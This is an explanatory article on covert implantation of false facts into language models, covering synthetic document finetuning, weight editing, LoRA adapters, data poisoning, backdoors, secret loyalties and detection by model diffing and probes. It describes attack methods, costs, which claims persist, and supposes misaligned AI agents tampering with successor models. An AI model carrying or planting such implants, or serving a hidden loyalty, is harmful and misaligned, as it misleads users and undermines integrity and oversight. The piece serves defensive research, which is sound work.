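# Covert knowledge implantation: hidden finetuning as a security threat to deployed language models

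## What implanting knowledge in a model means, and who could do it

Covert knowledge implantation is the practice of training specific content, true or false, into a language model without telling its users. The content is stored in the model's weights, and the model states it in the same tone as everything else. A common, harmless example comes from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), in which models that gave the usual advice to bake a cake at 350°F recommended 450°F after further training on documents that assumed 450°F was correct. A baker would notice the error, but someone asking about a medicine probably would not notice one implanted by the same training procedure.

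### Where a model keeps its facts

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next token is, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It writes one token at a time. Its behavior depends on its weights, usually billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. The weights contain no readable list of facts. Saying that a model knows the capital of France is shorthand for saying that its weights lead it to answer questions about the capital of France with "Paris".

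Anyone who wants to inspect a model will also meet activations and logits. As text passes through the model's layers, the weights convert it into activations, long lists of numbers that exist only while the model is processing that text. From the last activations the model computes logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula then turns the score $z_i$ of each token into a probability:

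$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In a made-up example, a model choosing the word after "Bake the cake at" gives "350" a score of 9 and "450" a score of 5. This makes "350" $e^4$, or about 55, times as likely as "450". Implanting the false temperature, 450, means changing the weights so that the two scores swap, in this sentence and wherever else an oven temperature for cake comes up.

Researchers have a fair idea of where in the network such a fact sits. A transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, combines attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, with feed-forward layers (also called MLP layers), which process each position on its own. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the feed-forward layer, minus some constants, as

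$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)\,V$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations at one position, $K$ and $V$ are matrices of weights, and $f$ is a simple nonlinear function. Each row of $K$ is a key, and the corresponding row of $V$ is its value. The better $x$ matches a key, the more of that key's value the layer adds. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an idealized example in which one number in the layer goes up when the text is about the Golden Gate Bridge, and a single large weight from that number to "in San Francisco" is enough to store the fact. In real networks, facts are spread over many weights. According to *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), the experiments that probed and edited these layers are strong evidence that large models store facts there.

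### What finetuning changes

Finetuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller dataset. The training program runs a passage through the model, compares the model's probabilities with the token that comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. Narrow finetuning uses passages that all concern one subject or behavior, so many small adjustments push the model in the same direction. For example, after training on enough recipes that say 450°F, the model gives "450" the higher score.

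Nobody has to retrain all the weights for this. The popular shortcut is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, who used adapters to add new facts to a model, write the change to a weight matrix $W_0$ as

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is small. Training changes only $B$ and $A$. When $d$ and $k$ are both 4,096 and $r$ is 8, $B$ and $A$ together have 65,536 trainable numbers, about 0.4% of the roughly 16.8 million in the frozen matrix $W_0$.

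An adapter this small can still store a lot of information. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) trained adapters to memorize random tokens, which have no pattern to exploit, so any prediction better than chance must come from stored information. The adapters stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with about 3.95 when all the weights of the same small model were finetuned. At 2 bits per parameter, a 40-million-parameter adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model could hold about 10 megabytes. This is an extrapolation, since the largest model measured had 1.5 billion parameters, and reciting a string is also easier than using a fact. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) found that an adapter's capacity is limited and that the limit rises with its rank. A false history of a drug would fit on one page, far below that limit.

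The kind of training matters more than the capacity available. Tan and colleagues also planted random two-digit codes among ordinary training examples. With supervised finetuning, which trains on the exact text of the desired answers, the model stored 92% of the information in the codes. With a reinforcement learning method, which only rewards good answers that the model itself produces, it stored none, because it almost never produced a code by chance. Since a model learns content it would not produce on its own from text that contains it, the finetuning documents are a natural place to look for an implant, if they have been kept.

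People publish adapters on model hubs as small separate files, which hosting software can load on demand. They can also merge an adapter into the model by adding $BA$ to $W_0$ and saving the sum. The result is one file with the same size and layout as the original model.

### When an implant is covert

A covert implant is specific content that someone deliberately puts into a model without telling its users. Making a model more cheerful doesn't count, because it adds no specific content. A common myth that a model picks up from the web doesn't count either, because nobody put it there on purpose. A cookware maker that announces that its assistant follows the house recipes has implanted content, but openly. The content need not be false, so undisclosed training on true but flattering statements about one company's products would count.

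*Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) names covert knowledge implantation as a threat and lists in full a set of implanted claims about Relyvrio, a real drug for the nerve disease ALS. According to the implanted story, an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration backed the drug by 12 votes to 0 in November 2022, and a trial showed 37% less functional decline than placebo and 6.2 months of extra median survival. The story also contains correct details, such as the drug's chemical composition. A patient who looked up the name and ingredients would find them correct and might well not check the other claims.

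Both examples come from synthetic document finetuning, or SDF, which trains a model on many machine-written documents that all take the chosen claims for granted. Safety researchers made both, and narrow finetuning has many open uses. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an essential tool for adapting models to particular tasks and for making research models with known odd properties. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a study in which it trained models on invented documents where Claude either never or frequently cheats to earn a high score, to test whether such descriptions alone would change behavior. A sign of finetuning therefore proves little by itself, because the same procedure can produce a clinic's specialist model, whose users know about the finetuning, or a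 covert implant, whose users don't.

Other hidden influences can produce the same answers without changing the weights. An operator (whoever runs the model as a service) can begin every conversation with a hidden system prompt, a block of instructions that could state that cakes bake at 450°F. A model with web search can fetch a page that contains the same claim. In both cases the claim is only in the text the model is processing, so the old answer returns when that text is removed. Slocum and colleagues also found that models often gave up a false fact when challenged if it came only from a prompt, but mostly kept to it if it had been trained in by SDF.

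People easily confuse knowledge implanted in a model with text the model finds through web search. This has happened with Russia's Pravda network, about 150 websites with millions of articles aimed at AI companies' web crawlers. Dave Banerjee, who studies AI integrity at the research group IAPS, found no good evidence that the articles have altered any model through training. Chatbots do sometimes cite the sites after a web search, when reliable sources on a topic are scarce. An operator can fix that by blocking the sites, but this would have no effect on implanted knowledge.

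### Poisoning, backdoors and secret loyalties

Data poisoning means planting harmful material in data that somebody else will train on, for instance by publishing it where crawlers will collect it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe the poisoning of public web data as "spray and pray", since the attacker cannot control whether the material survives filtering or has the intended effect. Someone who finetunes the model directly chooses the data and can test the result. Implants, backdoors and secret loyalties are possible results of either method.

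A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is present in the input, so even the right question won't reveal it without the trigger. The cake implant has no trigger. Everyone who asks about cake gets 450°F, so the implant stays hidden only because nobody knows what to ask.

A secret loyalty is a concealed disposition to advance the interests of one person or organization. Writers disagree about what qualifies. Banerjee and Aarne mean a model that schemes for its principal across many situations without a trigger. They think it differs from a backdoor mainly in how capable the model is, and that the training method may be identical. The definition in *Secretly Loyal AIs* requires only that the model serve a particular actor's interests and hide the fact. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, describe a spectrum. A backdoor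 has a fixed trigger and a fixed response, and it gradually becomes a narrow secret loyalty and then a general one as more circumstances set off the behavior.

Lamerton and Roger's own test models fall in the middle of the spectrum, because they combine a loyalty with something very like a trigger. The models, made with LoRA adapters, urge a user toward extreme acts, such as political violence, in favor of one politician, but only if the conversation shows that the user already holds extreme views that would help that politician. Otherwise they act as ordinary assistants. The spectrum seems the more useful picture for investigators, because it covers what people can build now and investigators don't first have to decide what counts as scheming.

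A single attack can fall into several of these categories. Suppose someone slips the false Relyvrio history into a medical dataset, and a software supplier finetunes a model on that dataset without reading it. Through poisoning, the model now contains an implant that the poisoner intended and the supplier did not. If the model gives the false figures only when the user claims to be a doctor, it also has a backdoor. If it covertly favors one drug company whatever the subject, it has a secret loyalty, and the implant is just one means of promoting that company.

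### The security property at stake

Computer security sorts threats by the property they damage. Stealing a model's weights breaks confidentiality, and knocking a service offline breaks availability. An implant breaks integrity, which Banerjee and Aarne define for AI as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise a model's outputs or behavior. A company can protect its weights from theft and keep its service running, yet still serve a tampered model. Banerjee and Aarne argue in *AI Integrity* that integrity gets the least attention of the three, since outages cost companies money directly and weight theft already has a detailed defensive framework. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), also classifies targeted and backdoor poisoning as integrity violations. It lists model poisoning,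 which corrupts the model itself, as a supply chain attack.

The word "secret" is important to that definition because implanting knowledge in a model can be authorized. Developers have the authority to alter their own models, and licenses for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, commonly allow other people to alter them. In both cases, the only objection is that users do not know about the change.

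### Who could do it

The developer can implant knowledge most easily, since it holds the weights, the data and the training pipeline, and outsiders see only the finished product. An insider needs access to some part of these. Engineers work on the pipeline every day, and executives can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. Banerjee and Aarne point out that the data for the later stages of training come mostly from private sources, so tampering with them requires an insider. An intelligence service could recruit one or break into the developer's network. Misaligned AI agents are another possible threat, because AI companies use their own models to write code and want them to automate research, which could give a model the chance to tamper with its successor's training.

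Those further down the supply chain can implant knowledge without the developer's cooperation. A firm that finetunes a model for law offices or clinics and resells it has a good reason to change the weights, so its customers expect the model to differ from the original and will not take a difference as a warning. A redistributor needs only an open-weight model and some rented computing power to train an adapter, merge it into the model and upload the result under a familiar-looking name. Vassilev warned in a NIST presentation that open models make backdoor poisoning easier, and the same openness makes it easier to implant knowledge.

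The host, the company that runs the model and sells its answers, can also advertise one set of weights and load another, as can an intruder with access to its servers. Banerjee singles out this "model swap" because it bypasses every protection of the training data, and recommends regularly checking the running weights against a signed record. More subtly, a host could attach an adapter for some requests and not for others. The base file would stay genuine, so checking that file alone would not reveal the change.

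Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely attackers. They think financially motivated criminals are unlikely to try because ransomware and theft pay better for less effort. But they are writing about the most advanced models at well-defended companies. Altering a free model to promote a product takes much less effort, so their ranking may not apply there.

### What an investigator can see

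With black-box access, an investigator can type questions and read the replies, as any customer can. To find the implanted knowledge in the cake model, they would have to think of asking about baking. Grey-box access adds the model's output scores, the logits or the probabilities computed from them. With these, the investigator can see that "450" has become more likely relative to "350", even in an answer where the model still writes "350". White-box access means having the weights, and with them the activations for any text. The investigator can then look for changes in how the model processes text unrelated to cake.

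That last approach needs a reference model, the version from before the finetuning in question. Minder and colleagues run the same text through both versions and subtract the activations at each layer $\ell$ and position $j$:

$$\delta_{\ell,j} = h^{\text{finetuned}}_{\ell,j} - h^{\text{base}}_{\ell,j}$$

Brzozowski and colleagues compare the two models' output scores instead, which requires only grey-box access. Their method does not work on services that reveal scores for only the few most likely tokens, or no scores at all. Comparing two versions of a model in this way to find out what finetuning changed is called model diffing. It suits altered copies of open-weight models, because the suspect model and the original are both public. Customers of a closed service usually have neither the earlier version nor the full scores. Closed models are therefore harder for outsiders to check, although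 fewer people are able to tamper with them.

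## Laboratory experiments that implant false facts

Most of the evidence on how deeply false facts can be implanted comes from safety researchers who put them into models themselves. Because they know exactly what they implanted, they can test for it directly. In 2024, editing a model's weights directly looked like the most concerning method, but their experiments have shifted that concern since 2025 to ordinary training on invented documents.

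### Overwriting a single fact

If feed-forward layers store facts as keys and values, one can change a fact by finding its entry and overwriting it. Knowledge editing does this by altering a small, chosen part of the weights, without training on documents. Each edit replaces one ending of a sentence with another. For example, an edit changes the ending of "The optimal temperature for cake baking is" from 350°F to 450°F.

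AlphaEdit, which Slocum and colleagues chose as the state of the art in 2025, first searches for the layer that holds the old fact. It records the activations $k_*$ that the subject produces there and the activations $v_*$ that lead to the new ending. Then it computes a change $\Delta$ to a weight matrix $W$ in that layer, aiming for

$$(W+\Delta)\,k_* \approx v_* \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta K_0 \approx 0$$

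where the columns of $K_0$ are activations from 20,000 samples of Wikipedia text. The first condition installs the new ending. The second makes the change cancel out on ordinary text, so that the model's other knowledge should survive.

Researchers considered model edits early on as a possible method of attack. The 2023 PoisonGPT demonstration used one, and *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (Chen et al., 2024) found that edits could insert false claims with little effect on a model's general knowledge and reasoning.

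A single edit changes only one association, but making a model speak well of Relyvrio requires a consistent committee vote, trial result and survival figure. Slocum and colleagues therefore split each false story into single-sentence claims and made an edit for each claim, but the edited models often picked up one part of a story and missed the rest. AlphaEdit represents the subject by the activations at its last token. These also carry information from everything earlier in the sentence, so long sentences produce muddled edits. Short sentences lack context, as in "The amendment passed by 52%-48%", which doesn't identify the amendment. Adding more rewordings of each claim brought no consistent improvement.

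The comparison was somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, whose design suits one-line replacements. An attacker who only needs one wrong name or number could still use an edit.

### Training on documents from an invented world

Synthetic document finetuning implants a false fact without trying to locate the stored one. Rowan Wang and colleagues described the pipeline in an April 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, and later experiments adapt it. They intended it for protective uses, such as replacing a model's dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods.

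The work starts with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including background, supporting reasons and consequences. If the claim is that gravity falls off with the cube of distance, for example, the description must state whether a year on Earth is still the same length, or the documents would contradict one another. A language model then plans, writes and revises many kinds of documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbooks. Finally, the target model trains on them by predicting the next token, as it did with its original training text. Although the documents are not conversations with users, the finished assistant gives 450°F to users who ask.

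Variety among the documents matters more than repetition. Slocum and colleagues kept the size of the collection fixed and varied the number of different writing instructions used to produce it. In the least varied collection, every document was a paraphrase of the same description. Models trained on paraphrases did about as well as the others on direct questions, but much worse on tasks that depended on the fact only indirectly. This is probably because paraphrases give a model practice only in stating the claim, whereas documents such as recipes or equipment manuals give it practice in using the claim. Investigators therefore cannot tell a shallow implant from a deep one by asking direct questions.

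The documents do not have to be convincing, either. The original Llama model rated many of them as obviously machine-written and still learned their content. The same team then added a notice to the top of every document saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. One version of the notice also listed the false parts. Belief in the most absurd facts fell, but belief in the more plausible ones hardly changed, even though the model could easily recognize the documents as false when asked to judge them. The only variation that blocked the implant completely was training on chats that told the model to pretend the claims were true. A company that finetunes on unread data therefore cannot rely on the model to disregard the bad documents in it.

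The method is inexpensive. Generating the documents for one fact cost roughly $16 to $80, depending on which model wrote them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) later adapted the method for a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters.

### Twenty-four facts, three methods

Slocum and colleagues ran the fullest comparison so far. They tried to implant 24 facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. They sorted the facts into classes by how plausible each was given what the model had already learned. Two of the classes refer to the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its original training data ends.

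| Class | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights protections in August 2022 |
| After the cutoff | 5 | The US abandoned its "Liberation Day" tariffs within days |

The cake story belongs to the egregious class because it includes not just a false oven temperature but also professional bakers using frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract.

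Of the four classes, claims about events after the model's training cutoff provide the weakest evidence. Nothing in the training data contradicted them, and the model often favored the implanted version even before finetuning. At least one item on the published list, the June 2025 attacks on Minnesota lawmakers, really happened.

The team implanted each fact using SDF, AlphaEdit and prompting. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts designed to be as persuasive as possible, and the team kept the one that worked best. In the behavioral tests, another Claude model compared each answer with descriptions of the true and false worlds and decided which one it fit. The team dropped ambiguous answers, so the reported rates are shares of the clear answers only. This matters most for facts after the cutoff, where the unmodified model declined to answer about half the time and the finetuned model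 about a fifth of the time.

The team aimed to measure what it calls belief depth, meaning how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, use "belief" only to mean that a model behaves as if it believed something. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?*, a partial replication of Wang and colleagues' work, argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs, and that measuring these tendencies is the core problem. The comparison therefore used several kinds of test, since a model can pass one and fail another.

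### Oven code and maintenance budgets

The first kind of test checks whether a model uses the fact without being asked about it. For the cake fact, Slocum and colleagues requested code for a smart oven, which needs a default temperature. They also asked about temperature-related safety rules for commercial bakery kitchens, and for a rough estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. In a published answer to such an estimation question, the SDF model based its estimate on 450°F.

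SDF and prompting both did well at this across the 24 facts, although models often didn't apply egregious facts in practical tasks such as writing code. AlphaEdit mostly failed. Models trained only on English documents gave the false answers as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English.

In one transcript, an implanted claim appeared in an answer about a distant subject. The claim was that financial traders unconsciously set prices at ratios from the Fibonacci sequence, a discovery credited to an invented researcher and backed by invented brain scans at Stanford. The models were asked how much tuition money certain finance programs in the northeastern United States bring in. The SDF model cited the brain scans as a reason for the programs' growth and estimated $66 million. The AlphaEdit model didn't mention the theory and estimated $23.4 million. The worry for users is that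 fictitious neuroscience appeared in the reasoning about tuition. The gap between the estimates may not be due to the implant, since the prompted model also mentioned the false theory and still estimated $23 million.

Other evidence suggests that implants do not always generalize this well. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes SDF on factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The training shifted the models' sentiment on directly related questions, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behavior in downstream tasks. Finetuning on conversations that stated liberal or conservative views did carry over to a downstream task, a test of gender bias.

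The two results may be compatible. Slocum and colleagues picked tasks whose correct answer changes if the implanted fact is true, such as choosing a setting for a smart oven. A gloomier picture of the gig economy doesn't imply any particular action, so a model can absorb it without behaving differently. If this explains the difference, an implanted number or event is more likely to affect a user's work than an implanted attitude presented as fact, at least when the attitude is taught through documents.

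### Trying to talk a model out of it

Prompting and SDF look similar until someone challenges the model. Slocum and colleagues did this in several ways. They gave the model a system prompt that began "You were just finetuned on something false" and told it to answer from common sense. They showed it a text containing the false claim and asked what was wrong with it. They also had a second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, debate it for four turns and point out contradictions. With the cake model, the opponent had to show that 450°F contradicts other things the model says about baking.

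False facts implanted through SDF mostly survived such challenges, while those implanted through prompting often did not. Models edited with AlphaEdit also did poorly, and some egregious false facts did not survive even when implanted through SDF.

The published transcripts cover the Kansas abortion amendment, which voters rejected in August 2022 but which passed by 52% to 48% in the implanted story. When the SDF model was warned that its training had included something false, it repeated that the amendment had passed and cited "verified information". The prompted model answered correctly after the same warning. When asked to find the error in a passage containing the false result, the SDF model raised a minor point about a six-week abortion ban and then repeated the false result. In the debate, it met each objection with more detail about rural turnout, whereas the prompted model ended by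 apologizing for a "problematic" account.

The debate was a fairly easy test. In the Kansas transcript, the opponent never cites the real result and argues only that so narrow a margin could not have had such large effects, which is a weak argument. Hard evidence was more effective, and belief in the implanted facts fell substantially when a simulated web search returned a full account of what really happened.

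This is of limited help to users, because a detailed false account from the same kind of search swayed the untouched model about as easily. Searching can correct an implant only if it finds good sources, and sometimes it finds bad ones, as with the chatbots that cited the Pravda sites.

Sutradhar and Roger repeated the push-back test on 25 models made from the much smaller Qwen3-8B, each implanted with one false fact. A simulated user first asked whether the model was sure, then said that authoritative references stated the opposite. The facts implanted with ordinary SDF again held up best.

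They focused mainly on a hybrid of training and prompting. They finetuned a single model on documents about many different false facts, each document preceded by a short statement of its fact in a marked slot in the prompt. They wanted the model to treat any statement in that slot as its own knowledge, including statements it had never trained on. On simple questions, the original model adopted such a statement without naming the prompt as its source 9% of the time. After training on 10,000 facts, it did so 86% of the time.

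Sutradhar and Roger built this as a research tool, but it complicates the earlier distinction between an implant and a hidden system prompt. An operator with such a model could change the false fact by editing a line of text, and no one could tell from the weights which fact was in use at any given time. But the hybrid holds up less well than ordinary SDF when challenged, especially on absurd claims and on events after the model's cutoff.

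### Letting the model think longer

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so more working might expose an implanted false fact. Slocum and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-32B with six implants, including the cake, the Relyvrio story and the Kansas vote. They asked the model for up to 30 steps of thought, for increasingly rigorous analysis, or to think aloud for anything from five seconds to a full working day. They also forced it to use an exact number of reasoning tokens. In every case they told it to question its knowledge and look for contradictions.

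Longer reasoning made almost no difference. In one transcript, the model reasoned about the cake question for nearly 1,000 tokens, noted that 350°F is common advice, and settled on 450°F. Models switched between the true and false claims partway through their reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. When they did, they tended to move away from absurd false claims and toward plausible ones.

The test stopped at about 1,200 tokens because Qwen3-32B only repeated itself beyond that point. Models that can reason productively for much longer might do better, but Slocum and colleagues doubt that longer reasoning alone is enough. Training for reasoning rewards solving problems, and few problems require a model to re-examine a fact it has always treated as settled.

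### What the activations show

A model could in principle give the false answer while its activations still mark the claim as false. To check, Slocum and colleagues used a truth probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations $h$ at the end of a statement and estimates the probability that the statement is true:

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

They fitted the weights $w$ and $b$ on 200 true and false statements about ordinary topics such as companies and plants, then applied the probe to the implanted facts. An implant passed if the probe classified the false statement as true and the corresponding true statement as false. Most SDF implants passed, apart from the most absurd ones. Most facts supplied only in a prompt also passed, which is a reason not to rely on this probe, because the prompted models had often abandoned the same facts when challenged.

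In a stricter version of the test, the team looked for any consistent difference between implanted facts and real knowledge. They used SDF to implant 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model, and added 20 subjects for which they had implanted nothing. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until every subject had been held out once. They included the implanted true facts so that the probe could not succeed merely by detecting recent training on machine-written text.

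This probe detected most of the false facts, but it missed every after-cutoff fact and three of the five before-cutoff facts. Detection also does not prove that the model "knows" a fact is false. When the team analyzed the probe, they found that it relied partly on signals related to hypothetical scenarios and to how normal or surprising a statement sounds, and the synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web text does.

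The method is also hard to use outside the laboratory. It is trained on a list of falsehoods known to have been implanted in the same model, and someone investigating another developer's model would not have that list.

Sutradhar and Roger used a different tool, which translates activations from the middle of the network into words. They counted how often words like "false" and "mistaken" appeared in the translations while the model produced a false statement. In SDF models, these words appeared for false facts in general but not for the implanted fact. A model that correctly rejects many other false claims may therefore still contain an implant.

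### Absurd claims stay brittle

An SDF model trained on a false inverse cube law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but the implant was fragile rather than deep. When asked to criticize a text that stated the law, the model correctly identified it as false. The implant also failed when Slocum and colleagues presented the true and false accounts side by side and asked the model which was more likely. Implants of egregious facts generally failed this test.

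The usual explanation is that an implanted fact competes with what the model already knows. Physics textbooks state the inverse square law and use it in many worked examples, so rephrasing a question can bring back the model's older knowledge. A committee vote on one drug appears in comparatively few documents, and little else depends on it.

Before any finetuning, the team gave the original model two-option questions and recorded the log probability it assigned to the false option. On most tests, this log probability accounted for around 60% of the variation in how well the 24 implants later worked. The model's verbal ratings of each claim's plausibility predicted much less of that variation.

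A brittle implanted belief can still be harmful. One egregiously false fact is that programmers everywhere use an "ignore below" comment and that nearly all code reviewers skip whatever follows it. The SDF model agreed with this in 80% of its clear answers to open questions, and the rate was 50% when the implant used far fewer distinct documents. A coding assistant with this belief could do damage long before anyone challenged the model on it.

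All this makes recent, obscure or technical claims better choices for an attacker than outrageous ones. They are also the claims a user is least able to check from memory. An investigator with limited time should therefore spend less of it testing whether the model still answers basic science questions correctly and more of it checking specialist details that somebody would profit from changing, using outside sources rather than the model's own answers.

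### Side effects that could give an implant away

Training on one subject tends to make a model bring it up. Slocum and colleagues asked a model with the Relyvrio implant how to write moving committee scenes for a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson. Its answer had a character read the Relyvrio results, including the invented 37% reduction in decline. The model also mentioned the drug in advice on choosing a career in healthcare policy.

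Questions about the training itself sometimes revealed the implanted subject too. When told that it had recently learned something false and asked what that might be, the model listed Relyvrio among its guesses. Models named the implanted subject about as often when asked about something *true* they had recently learned, so these answers reflected the subject's prominence rather than any recognition that the claim was false. Asking whether the model held any surprising beliefs was especially effective, probably because the documents often expressed surprise, so the same question may fail on an implant made from differently written text. Slocum and colleagues also greatly reduced these unprompted mentions without losing much of the belief, so a model that never mentions a subject out of place may still have an implanted belief about it. Comparing the model's activations with those of the original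 model detects related traces even on unrelated text.

Probes on two smaller Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, show that an implant can also change related beliefs, but that such changes are an unreliable sign of implantation. After the cake training, the smaller model assigned clearly higher probability to claims that would follow from the false baking advice. The larger model's probabilities for those claims hardly changed, although it had learned the advice itself.

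True and false statements in general also became harder to tell apart. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap between the average probability of truth for obviously true and obviously false statements shrank from 0.88 to 0.78 after the cake training. But finetuning the same model on mathematics shrank the gap to 0.75, so a smaller gap alone doesn't show that a model was trained on false facts.

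Sutradhar and Roger found a similar loss with a test that needs only the model's output scores. They asked whether each of 24 real and 24 fictional things was real, and recorded the probability $p$ of the answer "real". The score was

$$S = \bar p_{\text{real things}} - \bar p_{\text{fictional things}}$$

so that 1 is perfect discrimination and 0 is none. Some of the fictional things were famous, like Hogwarts. Others, such as the "Ondari River", were newly made up. Ordinary SDF models lost some of the original's ability to separate real from invented, while their scores on three standard tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic stayed within noise of the original's. A buyer who only compares benchmark results would see nothing wrong. The reality test has the advantage that the investigator does not need to guess the implant's subject, but a poor score would still only be a reason to look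 harder, since harmless finetuning might lower it as well.

Finetuning on one subject can change a model's outlook on unrelated ones. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports on models finetuned on texts about food and scored on a scale from scientific to credulous. After training on pseudoscientific food texts, a model scored 0.87 toward the credulous end on history and archaeology, and 0.58 on financial decisions. A finetuner who wanted only to promote a diet could end up with a model that is also gullible about investments, which users might notice sooner than the diet advice. However, these texts taught a way of judging evidence, and a single false fact about a committee vote gives a model much less to generalize from.

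### Real users and the strongest models

No person relied on any of these models. Researchers wrote questions to elicit the implanted facts, and in most of the behavioral tests another language model graded the answers. This is a sensible way to test whether an implant exists and how firmly it holds, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary user would encounter it, whether they would believe the answer, or whether they would act on it without checking.

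The other gap is the size and ability of the models. Slocum and colleagues tested open-weight models beyond Llama, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and found that larger models learned the false facts at least as well as smaller ones. They also finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series on synthetic chats, and the strongest model showed some of the firmest belief. First training Llama on thousands of paraphrases of Anthropic's blog post about SDF did nothing to protect it.

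Those trends suggest that more capable models will not be immune, but GPT-4.1 dates from early 2025 and is far behind the best models of late 2026. Sutradhar and Roger, who used models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, expect that stronger prior knowledge and better introspection could make false beliefs harder to install. Testing this on a leading closed model would require its developer's cooperation, or at least a finetuning service that accepts the documents.

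## Experiments on data poisoning and backdoors, and how direct implants differ

In the experiments described so far, the people who implanted a fact also ran the training. Most people with a reason to change what models say about a drug can't run the training, so they would have to poison data that somebody else trains on. Researchers have measured how much poisoned data this takes and, more recently, whether its effect survives later training.

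How much training follows the poisoned data depends on the stage at which it enters. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, teaches a model to predict text collected mostly from the web. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, using example conversations, human preferences between answers, and practice on tasks that a program can score. Poisoned web text enters during pretraining, so all of the developer's post-training comes afterwards and might undo the damage.

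### Medical misinformation in a pretraining corpus

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine*, describes the best-known experiment with false claims. The team altered the Pile, a public text collection that many developers have used for pretraining. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 medical topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They had GPT-3.5 write misinformation about these topics and used it to replace 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one of the three fields. Models trained on the altered collections gave more false answers about the targeted topics and more harmful answers on medical subjects the team had not targeted.

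The team then reduced the misinformation to 0.001% of the training data, and over 7% of the model's answers still contained something false. That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because small language models get medical questions wrong even without poisoning. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) puts the increase in harmful completions at 4.8%. If both figures describe the same test and the 4.8% means percentage points, the poisoning accounts for most of the wrong answers. If the 4.8% is a relative increase, nearly all of them would have appeared without it. Either way, poisoning at the lowest level made the model somewhat less reliable, which is a much weaker effect than making it recite one chosen claim.

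Alber and colleagues estimated that poisoning Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, at the same rate would take 40,000 articles, which would cost less than $100 to generate. This figure is a projection, since the researchers poisoned copies of the Pile and the models trained on those copies, not Llama 2 itself. NYU Langone, their own institution, nevertheless wrote in a summary that they had injected misinformation into GPT-4 and Llama 2.

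Five standard medical benchmarks did not distinguish the poisoned models from clean ones, and neither careful prompting nor instruction tuning, a common form of post-training, repaired them. The team had more success comparing medical phrases in the output with a knowledge graph, a database of established relations between medical concepts. This check caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and it doesn't depend on how a false claim got into the model. It would probably do less against the Relyvrio story, since a knowledge graph records facts such as which drug treats which disease and is unlikely to record how an advisory committee voted.

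### Counting documents instead of percentages

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data to implant a backdoor. If so, larger models would be safer, because their training sets are larger and the attacker would have to supply more text. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave the larger models proportionally more text, as developers normally do, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

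Each poisoned document began as ordinary text, then contained a trigger phrase followed by random tokens. A successfully backdoored model therefore writes normally until it meets the trigger, and then produces gibberish. The team measured gibberish by its perplexity, a standard measure of how unpredictable a text is:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 200 means that, on average, each token is as hard to predict as a choice among 200 equally likely ones. The team counted an increase of 50 after the trigger as a successful attack.

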